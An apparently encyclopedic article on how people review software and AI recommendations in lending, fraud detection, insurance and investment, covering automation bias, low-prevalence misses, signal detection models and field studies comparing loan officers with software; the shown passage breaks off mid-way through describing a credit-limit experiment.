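# Human oversight of AI-supported financial decisions

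## Where people check machine recommendations in finance

Human oversight of AI-supported financial decisions means having people check the output of software that assesses loans, payments, insurance claims and investments. Banks and insurers have long used such software. Early versions applied fixed rules, while more recent ones use machine learning, in which a model derives patterns from past data. An *automated evaluation* is any score, rating, alert or recommendation the software produces about one case. A *reviewer* is the person whose job is to check that evaluation and who can change the outcome. An *override* is a reviewer's decision that departs from the machine's recommendation.

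Human review of machine recommendations assumes that software will handle the volume and that a person will notice when it goes wrong. How far this holds depends first on what information reviewers receive, when they receive it, and what they are allowed to do about it. Consumer lending is a good example.

### One loan application, from form to appeal

*Crediting Humans* (Züger, Mahlow et al., 2025) reconstructs how German banks decide on consumer loans of up to about one million euros. Most of the team works at the Alexander von Humboldt Institute for Internet and Society (HIIG) in Berlin. One interviewee, who advises business customers at a German bank, described a couple whose case illustrates the whole process. The man had accepted a severance offer because he was close to retirement. His pension would start in ten months, and the severance pay easily covered the gap.

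An application like theirs begins with a form, which the customer fills in online or at a branch. A person can change the most at this stage, before the software has produced anything, because everything later depends on what goes into the fields. Front-desk staff help customers enter their finances correctly, but online applicants often have no such help. A banking expert in the study also complained that online forms lack a free-text field, so anything the form does not ask about stays out of the data. Such a form would miss the couple's severance arrangement.

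The software then produces two assessments. The bank computes an internal rating from its own records, such as income, expenses and past account transactions. A credit reference agency, in Germany usually Schufa, supplies an external credit score, which reflects missed payments and the number of credit cards and current loans. Some of the agency's data comes from third parties such as mobile phone companies. Front-desk staff can see the credit score, but at this stage they can do little more than correct the information the customer gave.

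The bank's system then turns these assessments into a traffic-light recommendation. Green means front-office staff should generally approve the loan, red means they should reject it, and yellow means the result is indecisive. According to the interviewees, simple rules produce the signal, without machine learning. The bank's management sets the rules and its IT staff build them into the system, so the people with the most influence over the recommendation never meet the applicant.

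A yellow light sends the application to a risk analyst, who specializes in judging whether borrowers will repay. German banks call this the "four-eyes" principle because a second person looks at the case. The analyst can consider additional criteria and decide largely independently of the system. Front-desk staff have much less discretion. According to HIIG's summary of the project, *The Human in the Loop in automated credit lending* (2025), they have no authority to decide where the data is clear, and they mainly advise and coordinate. The research paper describes slightly more discretion, with a mandate to override the system in special circumstances and a manual route around it when the facts don't fit the form. One adviser recalled parents on parental leave who got a home loan this way after a colleague suggested processing everything by hand.

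The couple with the severance pay needed that manual route. The adviser said the system would treat the man as someone who "currently has no income" and would always arrive at a negative result. If that result appears as a red light, the yellow-light procedure doesn't help the couple, because it sends only uncertain cases to the analyst and theirs looks certain. Someone at the front desk has to realise that the missing income is misleading and take the case out of the automated path. That person is using *soft information*, which is knowledge about a customer that is not in the model's data, such as what an interview reveals. Züger and colleagues thought this work was distinct enough to name and proposed calling it the "special case handling role".

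Soft information can also make lending decisions worse. The same adviser described how the credit department resisted a sound customer's application because another firm in the same industry had once defaulted. A financial researcher had heard a bank's representative say that the bank would refuse even a consumer loan if the employee had a bad gut feeling about an otherwise good application. Because some overrides introduce errors, the number of overrides is a poor measure of how many errors a bank's staff have corrected.

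Customers may be able to appeal after a decision. The Financial Stability Board's *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), a consultation draft from the body that coordinates national financial authorities, gives the example of customers who contest a loan refusal because they suspect bias. A person at the bank can then reopen the case and reverse the outcome, and the software need not produce anything new. But the applicant has to know what to dispute, and HIIG found that consumers often have little idea why a bank made its decision. The couple could at least point to the severance pay. Somebody with an error in a credit file may never hear of it, and a borrower whom the bank approved by mistake has no reason to complain.

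### What limits the reviewers' influence

The Humboldt researchers first used web searches and existing literature to draft a model of who does what in lending. A roundtable of 13 experts from banks, credit bureaus, research, consumer advocacy and other organisations then helped them refine it. Finally, they held 13 interviews with 19 experts. Ten worked for lenders, in jobs ranging from management to auditing and IT. The other nine included debt counsellors, lawyers, and representatives of Schufa and of BaFin, the German financial supervisor. The team coded the transcripts by theme and used the results to list the factors that shape a reviewer's decision.

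This method is good for finding out how a process works and what people inside it worry about. It cannot show how often reviewers override the system or how often they are right to do so, because the researchers measured neither. They say a comparison with full automation was beyond the study's scope. The high value that the interviewees placed on human expertise also calls for some caution, since many of them earn their living by it.

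One factor on the list is that staff poorly understood the system they used. Some who worked with it every day called it AI, while managers explained that it was a set of fixed rules. A reviewer who knows this can ask which rule produced the red light and whether it fits the customer, while one who thinks the system learns and can detect subtle patterns has a reason to defer to it. HIIG warns that this kind of ignorance can lead people to accept recommendations uncritically or to doubt them too much.

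Züger and colleagues point out that an employee whose bonus depends on the accuracy of forecasts will probably be more careful than one whose bonus depends on the volume of loans. The bank's attitude to mistakes also matters. Staff who fear serious consequences for a single wrong decision may study a case for longer, but they may also be less willing to override the recommendation, because doing so makes them personally responsible for the result. If the interface has no place for a customer's unusual circumstances, the reviewer may never learn of them.

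### Fraud alerts, insurance claims and investment advice

Across finance, people confirm or correct software's evaluations, but what they check varies. In fraud detection, software scans payments for suspicious patterns and raises alerts, and some institutions now use generative AI to draft the case account that an investigator works from. The Financial Stability Board describes a large international bank that has moved the human check to an earlier stage. Its system monitors more than 80 million signals a day and proposes new rules for intercepting fraud, and analysts must approve each rule before it takes effect. The system has helped to write or update three quarters of the bank's card fraud rules. If an analyst approves a bad rule, the mistake may affect many payments.

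Insurers use AI to handle claims, spot fraud and help set terms for new customers. At one large insurer, staff send the underwriting team (the people who judge which risks to accept) about 4,000 requests a month for a preliminary assessment of a client. Each assessment used to take one to three days to prepare. Software now drafts it in about 45 seconds, and the underwriters review the draft instead of forming the judgment themselves.

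In investment advice, software profiles the customer, plans a portfolio and rebalances it as markets move. The Financial Stability Board warns that such tools may recommend unsuitable products when they rely on incomplete or outdated data. A global bank has tested a tool that gathers research and drafts proposals for its corporate relationship managers, who then take them to clients. The tool cut preparation time by about half and allowed roughly three times as much client dialogue. Managers who use the saved time to see more clients can't also use it to check the proposals.

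### How far automation had gone by 2026

The board describes banks in mid-2026 as rapidly adopting AI for fraud detection, document handling and internal controls, but as more cautious about using it for core financial decisions. Several banks, though, had machine-learning models that approved or declined requests for credit, particularly for credit cards and car loans. In other cases, AI did preparatory work and a person made the decision. One medium-sized bank used generative AI to draft credit proposals for small and medium-sized businesses, which cut the work from more than a day to 15 minutes. The tool extracted financial data with just over 80% accuracy, so the people who approved the loans still had many errors to correct.

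Software vendors report much higher figures. *Banks expect to hand decisions to AI* (Gibson, 2026) describes a survey that SAS and Microsoft, which both sell AI software, ran with the research firm FT Longitude. It covered 300 banking leaders in 31 countries. All but one of the 300 banks used AI somewhere in credit and risk decisions, and 41% reported using AI agents, which plan and carry out tasks with little supervision. About 76% expected AI to make risk and credit decisions autonomously at scale by 2031.

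These vendor figures are hard to reconcile with HIIG's observation in December 2025 that adaptive AI was not yet widely used to assess creditworthiness. The gap is partly due to scope, since the survey covered many countries and counted any use of AI in credit or risk work, while the Humboldt team studied German consumer loans. Vocabulary may also contribute, because bank employees who call a rule-based system AI in interviews may do the same in a questionnaire. The 76% is a forecast by people in the industry, and the sponsors have a commercial interest in it. The survey is better evidence that near-total automation of credit decisions was still an expectation in 2026 than that it had happened.

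### Forms of oversight and kinds of reliance

"Human oversight" covers several arrangements that give people very different amounts of control. The table follows the board's draft of June 2026.

| Form of oversight | What people do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Human-in-the-loop | Approve each decision before it takes effect | Approving a health insurance claim |
| Human-on-the-loop | Monitor a system that acts alone, and step in when needed | Taking over from a chatbot when a customer becomes frustrated |
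| Human-in-command | Decide how much autonomy the system has and set its limits | Setting the boundaries for an AI agent |
| Kill switch | Halt the system or restrict what it can do | Disabling a trading algorithm |
| Appeal (contestability) | Reconsider an outcome at the customer's request | Reviewing a loan refusal |

A single lender can use several of these at once. The risk analyst who takes a yellow-light case is fully in the loop, because nothing happens until the analyst decides. The front-desk employee who passes on a green or red light appears to be in the loop too, but has little power to change the result. The board's draft calls oversight meaningful only if people have "sufficient ability, authority, and incentive to intervene". People who lack any of these are likely to *rubber-stamp* recommendations, which means approving them without examining them. Some banks also lack kill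 switches. In the SAS and Microsoft survey, 42% of banks had not defined one for AI models that cross preset limits.

In its final guidance, published in October 2026, the board asks firms to set clear, risk-based triggers for when an AI agent must obtain human approval, according to *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI* (2026), a Reuters story in The Express Tribune. *Routing* is the set of rules that decide which cases go to a person and which the system settles automatically. The traffic light is a simple example.

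Even a reviewer with full authority can rely on the machine too much or too little. *Automation complacency* is checking a system less because it is usually right. *Automation bias* is following the machine's recommendation instead of one's own judgment, even when other evidence contradicts it. With the couple's application, a complacent analyst never opens the file and so never learns of the severance pay, while an analyst with automation bias reads about it and refuses the loan anyway because the light was red. *Algorithm aversion* is the opposite tendency, rejecting a machine's advice even though it is better than one's own judgment. *Appropriate reliance* is accepting the recommendation when it is right and departing from it when it is wrong. This is hard because the reviewer does not know in advance whether the recommendation is right.

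### An illustrative lender

In an invented example, a lender's software makes 10,000 automated evaluations a day, and 100 of them (1%) are wrong, but nobody at the lender knows which. An evaluation is wrong if a careful person with all the relevant facts would have reached a different result, so a sound loan to a borrower who later falls ill and defaults does not count. Some of the 100 are refusals of people who would have repaid, like the couple with the severance pay, and others are approvals that the lender will regret. The lender has ten reviewers who can each spend six hours a day checking evaluations, which is 60 hours a day in total.

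The 1% is the lender's *error rate*, the share of automated evaluations that are wrong. The reviewers' *detection rate* is the share of the wrong evaluations shown to them that they catch. If reviewers see 50 of the day's 100 errors and catch 30, their detection rate is 60%, but 70 errors still get through, 20 because a reviewer missed them and 50 because no reviewer saw them. Reviewers can also make mistakes on the other 9,900 evaluations, which are correct. A *false alarm* is a correct evaluation that a reviewer or an automatic check treats as wrong, and it takes time to deal with even when someone fixes the mistake before the customer hears of it.

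## Why reviewers miss errors and misjudge when to trust the machine

A wrong evaluation can get past a reviewer in two ways. The reviewer can miss the error, or can disagree with the software but wrongly defer to it. An analyst who skims the application of the couple with the severance pay will see no reason to disagree. Even an analyst who reads it properly still has to decide whether the severance pay justifies overruling a red light, and reading more carefully will not settle that.

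Psychologists have studied both problems for decades, mostly in flight simulators, X-ray reading rooms and computer experiments. Many of these tasks are faster and more visual than reading a loan file, so the direction of the results is more likely to apply to lending than the exact percentages.

### Monitoring a system that usually works

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, ran the classic experiments on automation complacency. Forty people flew a simulated aircraft on a PC for four 30-minute sessions. They steered by hand and managed the fuel while an automatic routine checked for malfunctions, and they had to spot the ones it missed. For some participants, the routine's reliability (the share of malfunctions it detected) stayed at either a high or a low level. For the others, it switched between high and low every ten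 minutes.

After about 20 minutes, people with the constant routine were substantially worse at noticing its failures than people whose routine kept changing. But when monitoring was the only task, people caught the failures very efficiently, and the routine's reliability made no difference. So the participants were able to see the failures, but when they had several tasks at once, they seem to have stopped looking at the automated one.

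A bank employee who confirms green lights between phone calls and appointments has a similar job. In *Trust, automation bias and aversion*, a review of research relevant to credit scoring, Gsenger and Strle (2021) report that complacency occurs especially with highly reliable systems and affects experts as well as novices. They also cite research suggesting that complacency may be a way of coping with a heavy workload. If so, telling staff to be more vigilant without reducing their workload probably won't help much.

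### When errors are rare

Good software leaves few errors to find, which makes them easier to miss, even for a reviewer with nothing else to do. In 2005 the psychologists Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner showed untrained volunteers cluttered images that resembled X-rays of luggage and asked whether each one contained a tool. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search* (Fleck and Mitroff, 2007) gives these figures for the original experiment.

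Wolfe's *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* describes a later test with radiologists. Breast cancer screening in North America finds only three or four cancers per thousand women, and no radiologist can read thousands of extra images for an experiment. The researchers therefore used the same 100 mammograms, half of them showing cancer, in two settings. Radiologists first read them as a set, in which cancer was common. In the other setting, the researchers mixed them into the hospital's normal workload over many months, with the radiologists' consent, so cancer stayed rare. Radiologists missed about 30% of these cancers in the normal workload, more than twice the rate in the test set, and raised somewhat fewer false alarms.

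Fleck and Mitroff had doubted that rarity makes people worse at seeing. They suspected that volunteers often saw the rare tool but pressed the "absent" key anyway because they had fallen into a rhythm of pressing it. To test this, they gave half of their 20 participants a key for correcting the previous answer. Participants without the key missed 10% of tools when half the images contained one and 31% when only 2% did. Those with the key missed 4% and 10%, and the difference between those two rates was not statistically significant.

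The hospital study is a better guide to loan review than the experiment, because reviewing a loan application is closer to reading a mammogram than to pressing a key every three seconds. The experiment also had only ten people in each group, so it could easily have missed a moderate effect. Fleck and Mitroff expected radiologists to avoid the problem because they spend 30 to 90 seconds on a scan, but the later hospital result went against them. A lender could fix the problem with an undo button if slips of the finger were the whole explanation, but the hospital result suggests they are not.

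Some kinds of error may also be much rarer than the lender's overall error rate suggests. Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes data from a game in which players look for 78 kinds of illegal item in luggage. Players found 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. The rarest items may have differed in other ways too, such as shape, so rarity may not explain the whole gap. Still, a lender whose evaluations are wrong 1% of the time might see a case like the severance couple's only once in several thousand applications, and a reviewer who is good at catching the usual mistakes could miss it.

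### Where reviewers draw the line

Signal detection theory, a standard tool in psychology, helps explain these results. It separates *sensitivity*, how well a person can tell wrong cases from correct ones, from the *cut-off*, how suspicious a case has to look before the person acts. A reviewer with good sensitivity can still miss most errors if the cut-off is high.

In a simple illustrative model, a reviewer feels some level of suspicion about each case. Suspicion averages 0 for correct cases and 2 for wrong ones, and in both groups it follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. Psychologists call the distance between the averages, measured in standard deviations, d′ ("d-prime"), so here d′ = 2. Because the curves overlap, some correct cases look odd and some wrong ones look fine, so any cut-off the reviewer uses will produce some mistakes.

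The best cut-off is the point where flagging a case and letting it pass have the same expected cost. If *p* is the share of cases that are wrong, that point is:

cut-off = d′/2 + (1/d′) × ln[((1 − *p*)/*p*) × (cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss)]

Here ln is the natural logarithm. When half the cases are wrong and both mistakes are equally bad, the logarithm is zero and the best cut-off is 1, halfway between the averages. When 1% of cases are wrong, (1 − *p*)/*p* is 99 and the best cut-off rises to 3.3, so a typical wrong case, at 2, no longer looks suspicious enough to flag.

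| Share of cases that are wrong (illustrative) | Cost of a miss, in false alarms | Best cut-off | Errors caught | Correct cases flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 1.0 | 84% | 16% |
| 1% | 1 | 3.3 | 10% | 0.05% |
| 1% | 20 | 1.8 | 58% | 3.6% |

Suppose the lender's reviewers could look at all 10,000 evaluations in a day. If a missed error and a false alarm count as equally bad, reviewers using the best cut-off would catch about 10 of the 100 errors and raise about 5 false alarms. That leaves 95 mistakes, compared with 100 if nobody had checked. If they kept the cut-off at 1, they would catch 84 errors but also flag about 1,570 correct evaluations. So a reviewer who lets nine in ten errors through may be neither lazy nor careless. When errors are this rare and this hard to tell apart from correct cases, letting most of them through keeps the total number of mistakes lowest.

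Equal costs are often unrealistic, since a bad loan can cost far more than a second look at a good one. If a miss costs 20 times as much as a false alarm, the best cut-off falls to 1.8. The reviewers would then catch 58 of the 100 errors and flag about 356 correct evaluations, roughly six for every error they catch. But they will only move their cut-off this far if they feel those costs themselves. Reviewers may never face the consequences of an error they missed, while a false alarm annoys a customer and slows down the queue the same day.

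Better information can help more than changing the cut-off. If the reviewers had a document that raised d′ from 2 to 3, they would catch about 49 of the 100 errors with about 12 false alarms, even if they treated a missed error and a false alarm as equally bad.

The experiments fit this model fairly well. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications on visual search. When targets became rare, people's cut-offs rose by a standardised difference of 1.8, which is very large for psychology, but their sensitivity did not reliably change. The size of the shift is somewhat uncertain, because smaller studies tended to report larger shifts and Caruso and colleagues could analyse fewer than half of the roughly 140 comparisons that qualified.

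The shift was also larger in experiments where people learned after every image whether they had been right, possibly because nearly all of this feedback confirmed that there was nothing to find. Loan reviewers get slower and patchier feedback. A bad approval can take months to turn into a default, and a sound applicant whom the bank refused usually goes elsewhere. The laboratory results may therefore overstate how far rarity alone moves a loan reviewer's cut-off.

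Kunar, Moronfolu and Jagota (2025), in *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*, moved the cut-off in the other direction. Untrained volunteers searched 500 mammograms, 20 of which contained a cancer. The researchers falsely told some of them that they were missing about 40% of the cancers and that most people missed 20%. These volunteers missed fewer cancers than people who got no feedback, but they also raised more false alarms, and they did not get measurably better at telling mammograms with cancer from those without. If a manager scolds reviewers for missed errors, the reviewers will probably catch more errors but also delay more customers whose files have nothing wrong.

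### Boredom and fatigue

The model assumes that the reviewer is paying attention. *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (Dewis, Hout and colleagues, 2026) tested that assumption on 60 people, who each searched for a letter T among Ls more than 1,400 times. The T appeared in half the displays for some participants and in a tenth for others. After one in four searches, participants reported whether they had been thinking about the task or something else. They missed more targets when their minds had wandered, and in several analyses their minds wandered more when targets were rare. Once the researchers accounted for mind wandering, the rarity of the targets often added little to their predictions of accuracy.

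This fits poorly with the account based on cut-offs, because someone whose mind is wandering is not weighing consequences. But the paper's title claims more than its data show. One analysis still found a direct effect of rarity on misses. The statistical model that fitted the misses best also had no link between rarity and mind wandering, so it cannot explain why people missed rare targets more often. Dewis and colleagues conclude that rarity probably causes misses both by making minds wander and by changing the search directly. They also think they may have underestimated mind wandering, because asking people about it so often could have drawn their attention back to the screen.

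Patrick Hall, who teaches at the George Washington University School of Business, makes the same point about banks in American Banker's *Another potential AI problem*. He says that if reviewers check a system every day and never find anything wrong, "your brain will tune out." Leigh Coney, a consultant quoted in the same article, argues that constant vigilance is no solution because trying to maintain it exhausts people, who then make more errors. Coney adds that experts learn to judge work quickly by its structure and tone. AI output usually has the right structure and tone even when its content is wrong, so an expert's quick check may miss the error.

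How much people tire probably depends on how much the work matters to them. Kunar and colleagues cite research suggesting that the decline in vigilance seen in laboratories may not occur when clinicians read real mammograms. In one of their experiments, volunteers missed fewer cancers after the researchers stressed the medical importance of the task. Signing a pledge to do their best helped people who searched for letters but not people who searched for cancers, perhaps because the cancer task was already motivating. Confirming credit recommendations may be more like searching for letters, especially if reviewers never hear what happened to the customer.

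### Whose judgment to prefer

Even when a reviewer notices a problem, the software's good record is a reason not to intervene. Suppose the software judges 95% of loan applications correctly and the reviewer 80%. Each can only approve or refuse an application, and their errors are independent, so the reviewer is no more likely to misjudge an application the software got wrong than one it got right.

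In an illustrative batch of 1,000 applications, the software is right 95% of the time and the reviewer 80%. The reviewer is wrong in 190 of the 950 cases the software gets right, and right in 40 of the 50 it gets wrong. They therefore disagree 230 times, and the reviewer is right in 40 of those cases, or about 17%. A reviewer who always overrides the software lowers accuracy from 95% to 80%, while one who always defers keeps it at 95% but adds nothing. At the illustrative lender, whose software is right 99% of the time, the same reviewer would be right in about 4% of disagreements.

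Assuming that the reviewer and the software make errors independently favors the reviewer, because a reviewer who reads the same incomplete form as the software will tend to make the same mistakes. If the reviewer in the batch of 1,000 is wrong every time the software is, the reviewer is never right when the two disagree. With these accuracy rates, the reviewer can be right in at most 20% of disagreements, which happens when the two never make a mistake on the same application.

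The odds change when the reviewer knows something about the particular case. The 95% is an average, and the software may do much worse with some customers. Suppose it is right only 60% of the time about people whose income is about to change, while the reviewer, who can ask them about it, is still right 80% of the time. The reviewer is then right in about 73% of disagreements about these customers. If errors are independent and there are only two possible answers, the more accurate of the two on that type of case is more likely to be right when they disagree.

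Soft information can justify an override for the same reason. The adviser in the severance case knows a decisive fact and knows that the system cannot take it into account. That is a much stronger reason to override than a general feeling that the recommendation is off, since such feelings are already part of the 80%. But reviewers can only pick their cases this way if they know where the software is weak, and some of the German bank staff in the study by Züger and colleagues did not even know whether their system learned from data or followed fixed rules.

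### What people do when the AI is mostly right

In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) ran two experiments in which people judged the answers of an AI that was right 75% of the time. Confirmation bias is the tendency to look for and favour information that supports what one already believes, in this case that the AI was probably right.

In the first experiment, 192 people recruited online each answered four two-choice questions, one each on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an artificial language. Participants gave their own answer, discussed the question with OpenAI's GPT-3.5 for as long as they liked, and then answered again. The researchers had chosen the questions so that the model's direct answer was right on three of the four.

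People were right 55% of the time before they talked to the AI and 71% of the time afterwards, but they would have reached 75% by copying its direct answers. They trusted the AI too much on some questions and too little on others. Each participant faced one question on which the AI's direct answer was wrong, and people got 72 of these 192 questions right. Given the 71% overall, they must also have answered about 100 questions wrongly on which the AI's direct answer was right, which is more than the 72 they gained by not following its wrong answers.

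Even the 72 successes are a little less impressive than they seem, because in 20 of them the AI supported the correct answer in the conversation, although it had answered the same question wrongly when the researchers tested it beforehand. In 40, participants came closer to real checking, for example by asking questions until the AI contradicted itself or by piecing together the correct answer from several replies.

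Before the conversation, half of the participants also read two arguments by the AI, one for each possible answer. Reading them did not significantly improve accuracy overall, but these participants did better on the questions that the AI had got wrong. The researchers had not planned that comparison, so it needs repeating, but it suggests that a reviewer may benefit from seeing the case against a recommendation as well as the case for it.

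The second experiment gave people much more time. The researchers hired 106 freelancers in the United Kingdom to answer 48 questions each over several weeks. For each question, the freelancers rated their confidence, read GPT-4's answer and reasoning, and rated their confidence again. They then spent about 20 minutes researching the question online, without AI tools, before giving a final answer. They knew the AI was "correct most of the time, but not all of the time". Half also got a list of AI-written questions to guide their research.

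The list did not help. People who had it were right 73% of the time and people without it 74%, and neither group did better than the AI alone. On average, people became more confident in the AI's answer after researching it, even when it was wrong. This was also true of the freelancers who could earn an extra $15 for every correct answer. Recchia and colleagues suspect that people treated any fact that supported part of the AI's reasoning as support for its conclusion. A credit reviewer could easily make the same mistake by confirming the income, address and job title in a draft proposal and then feeling surer of a recommendation that is flawed for another reason.

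Another ten people did the same research without seeing any AI answers and were right 73% of the time. Two of them scored higher than any of the 106 people in the main experiment. The group was small and not randomly assigned, so this proves little, but it raises the possibility that the AI's answers held back some of the best researchers.

The experiment's participants were also not specialists, unlike risk analysts. The questions that misled GPT-4 may also have been ones where search results mislead people, in which case some of the added confidence in wrong answers came from bad evidence rather than a biased reading of it. Deferring to the AI was also often sensible. In the first experiment, the AI was right 75% of the time, while people working alone were right 55% of the time. If their errors were independent, the people would be right in only about 29% of disagreements.

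Deference also has causes that have little to do with accuracy. Gsenger and Strle list three explanations for automation bias from earlier research: people prefer to save mental effort, they think automated systems are better at analysis than they are, and they do less when they share responsibility with someone or something else. They also describe child welfare workers in Pennsylvania who tended to adjust their own risk estimates to match a model's, although they were free to differ. Police officers who used software to plan patrols followed its routes without question, because they would have had to justify any departure. A bank that asks for a written reason for every override, but none for an approval, creates the same incentive.

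### Rejecting good advice

Algorithm aversion is the opposite mistake. In a series of experiments, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) let people choose whether to rely on a statistical model's forecasts or on a human's, often their own. People who had watched the model make forecasts, and so had seen some of its mistakes, were less likely to choose it than people who had not, even when they had seen it do better than the human. Participants seemed to forgive a person's mistakes more easily than a machine's.

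Trust also depends on the type of decision. Gsenger and Strle describe a study whose participants trusted people and algorithms equally with mechanical tasks but trusted algorithms less with tasks that seemed to need human judgment. Lending involves both, since a reviewer may trust the computer with the debt ratio but think a person should judge the applicant's character. In another experiment in their review, participants could pay for an algorithm's help with solving mazes. Telling them how many other people used the algorithm persuaded them more than telling them how accurate it was. Colleagues' habits may similarly influence reviewers more than the accuracy figures in a manual.

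Aversion and automation bias can occur in the same team, and even in the same person. In the first experiment by Recchia and colleagues, participants gave up correct answers and accepted wrong ones within a session of four questions. A reviewer may also ignore the software for weeks after it makes one embarrassing mistake, then drift back to approving everything. An average override rate would not reveal this, because unnecessary overrides in one month could offset missing ones in the next.

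### Losing the skill to disagree

The reviewer's own accuracy may also decline with AI use. The best-known evidence comes from medicine. Budzyń and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four centres in Poland that had introduced AI to help doctors spot polyps. In examinations carried out without AI, doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, about 28% of the time before the centres introduced it and about 22% afterwards.

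The study compared two periods and did not assign doctors at random, so differences in patients or workload may account for part of the drop. Spotting a polyp on a screen is also a different skill from judging whether a borrower will repay. But the possible cause, lack of practice, also exists in finance. Underwriters who used to write their own assessments and now review machine drafts get less practice forming a judgment from scratch.

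A modest loss of skill would matter most in disagreements. If the reviewer in the earlier illustration fell from 80% to 70% accuracy while the software stayed at 95%, the reviewer would be right in about 11% of disagreements instead of 17%. The reviewer would then have even more reason to defer to the software, and deferring would further reduce their practice.

### What bankers say about the problem

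In a 2026 survey reported by American Banker, Wolters Kluwer, which sells compliance software and services, asked 230 US bank professionals which human factor posed the greatest risk to their AI safety framework. Automation bias came first (34%), followed by misaligned incentives (27%), a skills gap (21%) and "shadow AI" (17%), which usually means staff using AI tools without their employer's approval.

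The survey shows which risk these bankers worry about most, so the 34% doesn't measure how often reviewers in their banks accept a wrong recommendation. The options also overlap, since a reviewer may defer to the software because of poor incentives or a lack of skill. Elaine Duffus, a consultant at Wolters Kluwer, had expected one of those two to come first, and she still sees a connection to deference. If a bank rewards people for getting through a process quickly, she told American Banker, "they're probably going to defer to the AI and say it looks good."

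## What field studies found when people had the final say

Most of the experiments in the previous section took place in laboratories or online, but other researchers have worked with real lenders and banks, where they could compare people's decisions with the software's and measure late payments, defaults and profit. Their results seem to conflict. At a large American car lender, software working alone outperformed human underwriters. At a small-business lender in China, loan officers who could change the software's recommendations made slightly more profit than the software would have alone.

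The findings conflict partly because some studies compared people with software, while others measured whether people improve on a recommendation they have already seen. Only the second comparison tests human oversight directly.

### Repayments that lenders never observe

A lender can find out whether an applicant will repay only by making the loan, so it cannot tell a correct refusal from a mistaken one. This *selective-outcome problem* can badly distort comparisons between people and software.

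Suppose software recommends refusing 200 loan applicants, of whom 100 would repay and 100 would default. Loan officers interview all 200, approve 50 and refuse the rest. Of the 50 new borrowers, 45 repay. Half of the software's refusals were right, but anyone who looks only at the lender's records will see that 90% of the overrides turned out well, and may conclude that nearly all the refusals were wrong. The records also make the officers' decisions look better than they were, because they don't show that 55 of the people the officers turned away would have repaid.

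Researchers have several partial remedies. They can assign applications at random to people or to software, so that both start with the same mix of applicants. They can study decisions about how much to lend, which matter even when the lender approves nearly everyone. Or they can use old loans whose outcomes are already known.

### Software against human underwriters

*Rise of the Machines* (Jansen, Nguyen and Shams, 2021) studied one of the ten largest car lenders in the United States, which introduced automated underwriting in 2013 but kept its human underwriters. The lender assigned each application to the automated system or a human underwriter with equal probability. The study covered about two million applications from 4,000 dealerships, and roughly 140,000 of those applications became loans.

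The human underwriters' loans had an average profitability of 26.4%, and the software's were 2.7 percentage points more profitable, an improvement of about 10%. The software's interest rates were 0.44 percentage points higher, and its borrowers were 1.6 percentage points less likely to default.

The gap was much wider where underwriters had a reason to compromise their judgment. The lender placed restrictions on high-risk borrowers who wanted to borrow more than 125% of the car's value. Because lenders bid against each other for these loans, an underwriter who wanted to win a risky loan could keep it just below the limit and offer a competitive rate. Just below 125%, the human underwriters' borrowers had lower credit scores, more debt and more past bankruptcies than the software's. After three years, the default rate on loans in this range was 8 percentage points lower for the software than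 for the human underwriters.

People also did worse than software on difficult cases. The version of *Rise of the Machines* published in 2025 reports that the two performed about equally well on simple, low-risk loans. As loans became riskier and more complex, the underwriters' performance fell sharply, while the software's stayed fairly stable.

Random assignment solves part of the selective-outcome problem. Both sides received the same mix of applicants, so any difference between their loans comes from how they chose and priced them. But nobody knows how the refused applicants would have repaid, so the experiment cannot count wrongful refusals. A higher profit per loan does not guarantee a higher total profit, which also depends on how many loans each side makes. Many of the loans were still running, so Jansen and colleagues had to estimate the remaining payments. For about 19,000 loans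 that they could follow to the end, the software's advantage was similar, at 2.5 percentage points.

The study's main weakness as evidence on human oversight is that the underwriters and the software worked separately. The result is very useful to a lender thinking of replacing its underwriters, but less useful to one that wants them to check the software, because nobody in the experiment did that.

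In *Assessing Human Information Processing in Lending Decisions*, Liu (2020) used records from a large Chinese small-business lender to study why people perform worse than software. The lender randomly assigned borrowers to loan officers. The officers saw each borrower's recorded data, such as accounts and demographic details, and could phone the borrower for more information before deciding.

Liu trained a model on part of the records to predict repayment. He then used the rest to calculate that profit would have been at least 38% higher if the lender had given larger loans to the borrowers the model rated as safer. The officers' decisions reflected whatever they had learned on the phone, so the model did better than the officers with less information.

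Liu built a separate model to imitate each officer's decisions and see where the officers went wrong. The officers seemed to use between 25 and 56 pieces of data, while 147 were useful for predicting repayment. They tended to treat each piece as a simple plus or minus and missed more complicated patterns. They also overreacted to striking bad news about a borrower, such as a large negative figure in the accounts, and lent that borrower too little.

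The officers had information that the model lacked. Liu compared each decision with the one the imitation model predicted from the recorded data. The difference strongly predicted how the loan turned out, which suggests that the officers had picked up useful soft information. Striking figures led them to misjudge the data, but also prompted them to ask questions and gather more soft information.

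Liu then tried to combine the two strengths. He trained a model on the loans of the officers who were best at gathering soft information, so that it gave more weight to recorded data that correlated with what those officers had learned. This model made better decisions than either the officers or the original model.

All of these profit gains are estimates, because the lender never used Liu's rules. The selective-outcome problem is milder here than at the car lender because the officers mainly decided how much to lend. But Liu still had to estimate how borrowers would have repaid loans of a different size.

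### Letting lenders adjust a recommendation

In *Machine + Man*, Costello, Down and Mehta (2019) ran an experiment with 428 lenders that could already see the software's recommendations. The lenders were companies that supply goods and let customers pay later (trade credit). All subscribed to Credit2B, a platform that uses a neural network to score customers and recommend a credit limit for each. The average lender had more than 7,000 customers, too many to study each one closely.

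At the end of November 2018, a randomly chosen half of the lenders got an on-screen slider that started at the recommended limit. They could move it up or down if they had private information about the customer. The other half saw only the recommendation. They could still depart from it, but often only within bounds set by their employers, so the experiment compares more discretion with less.

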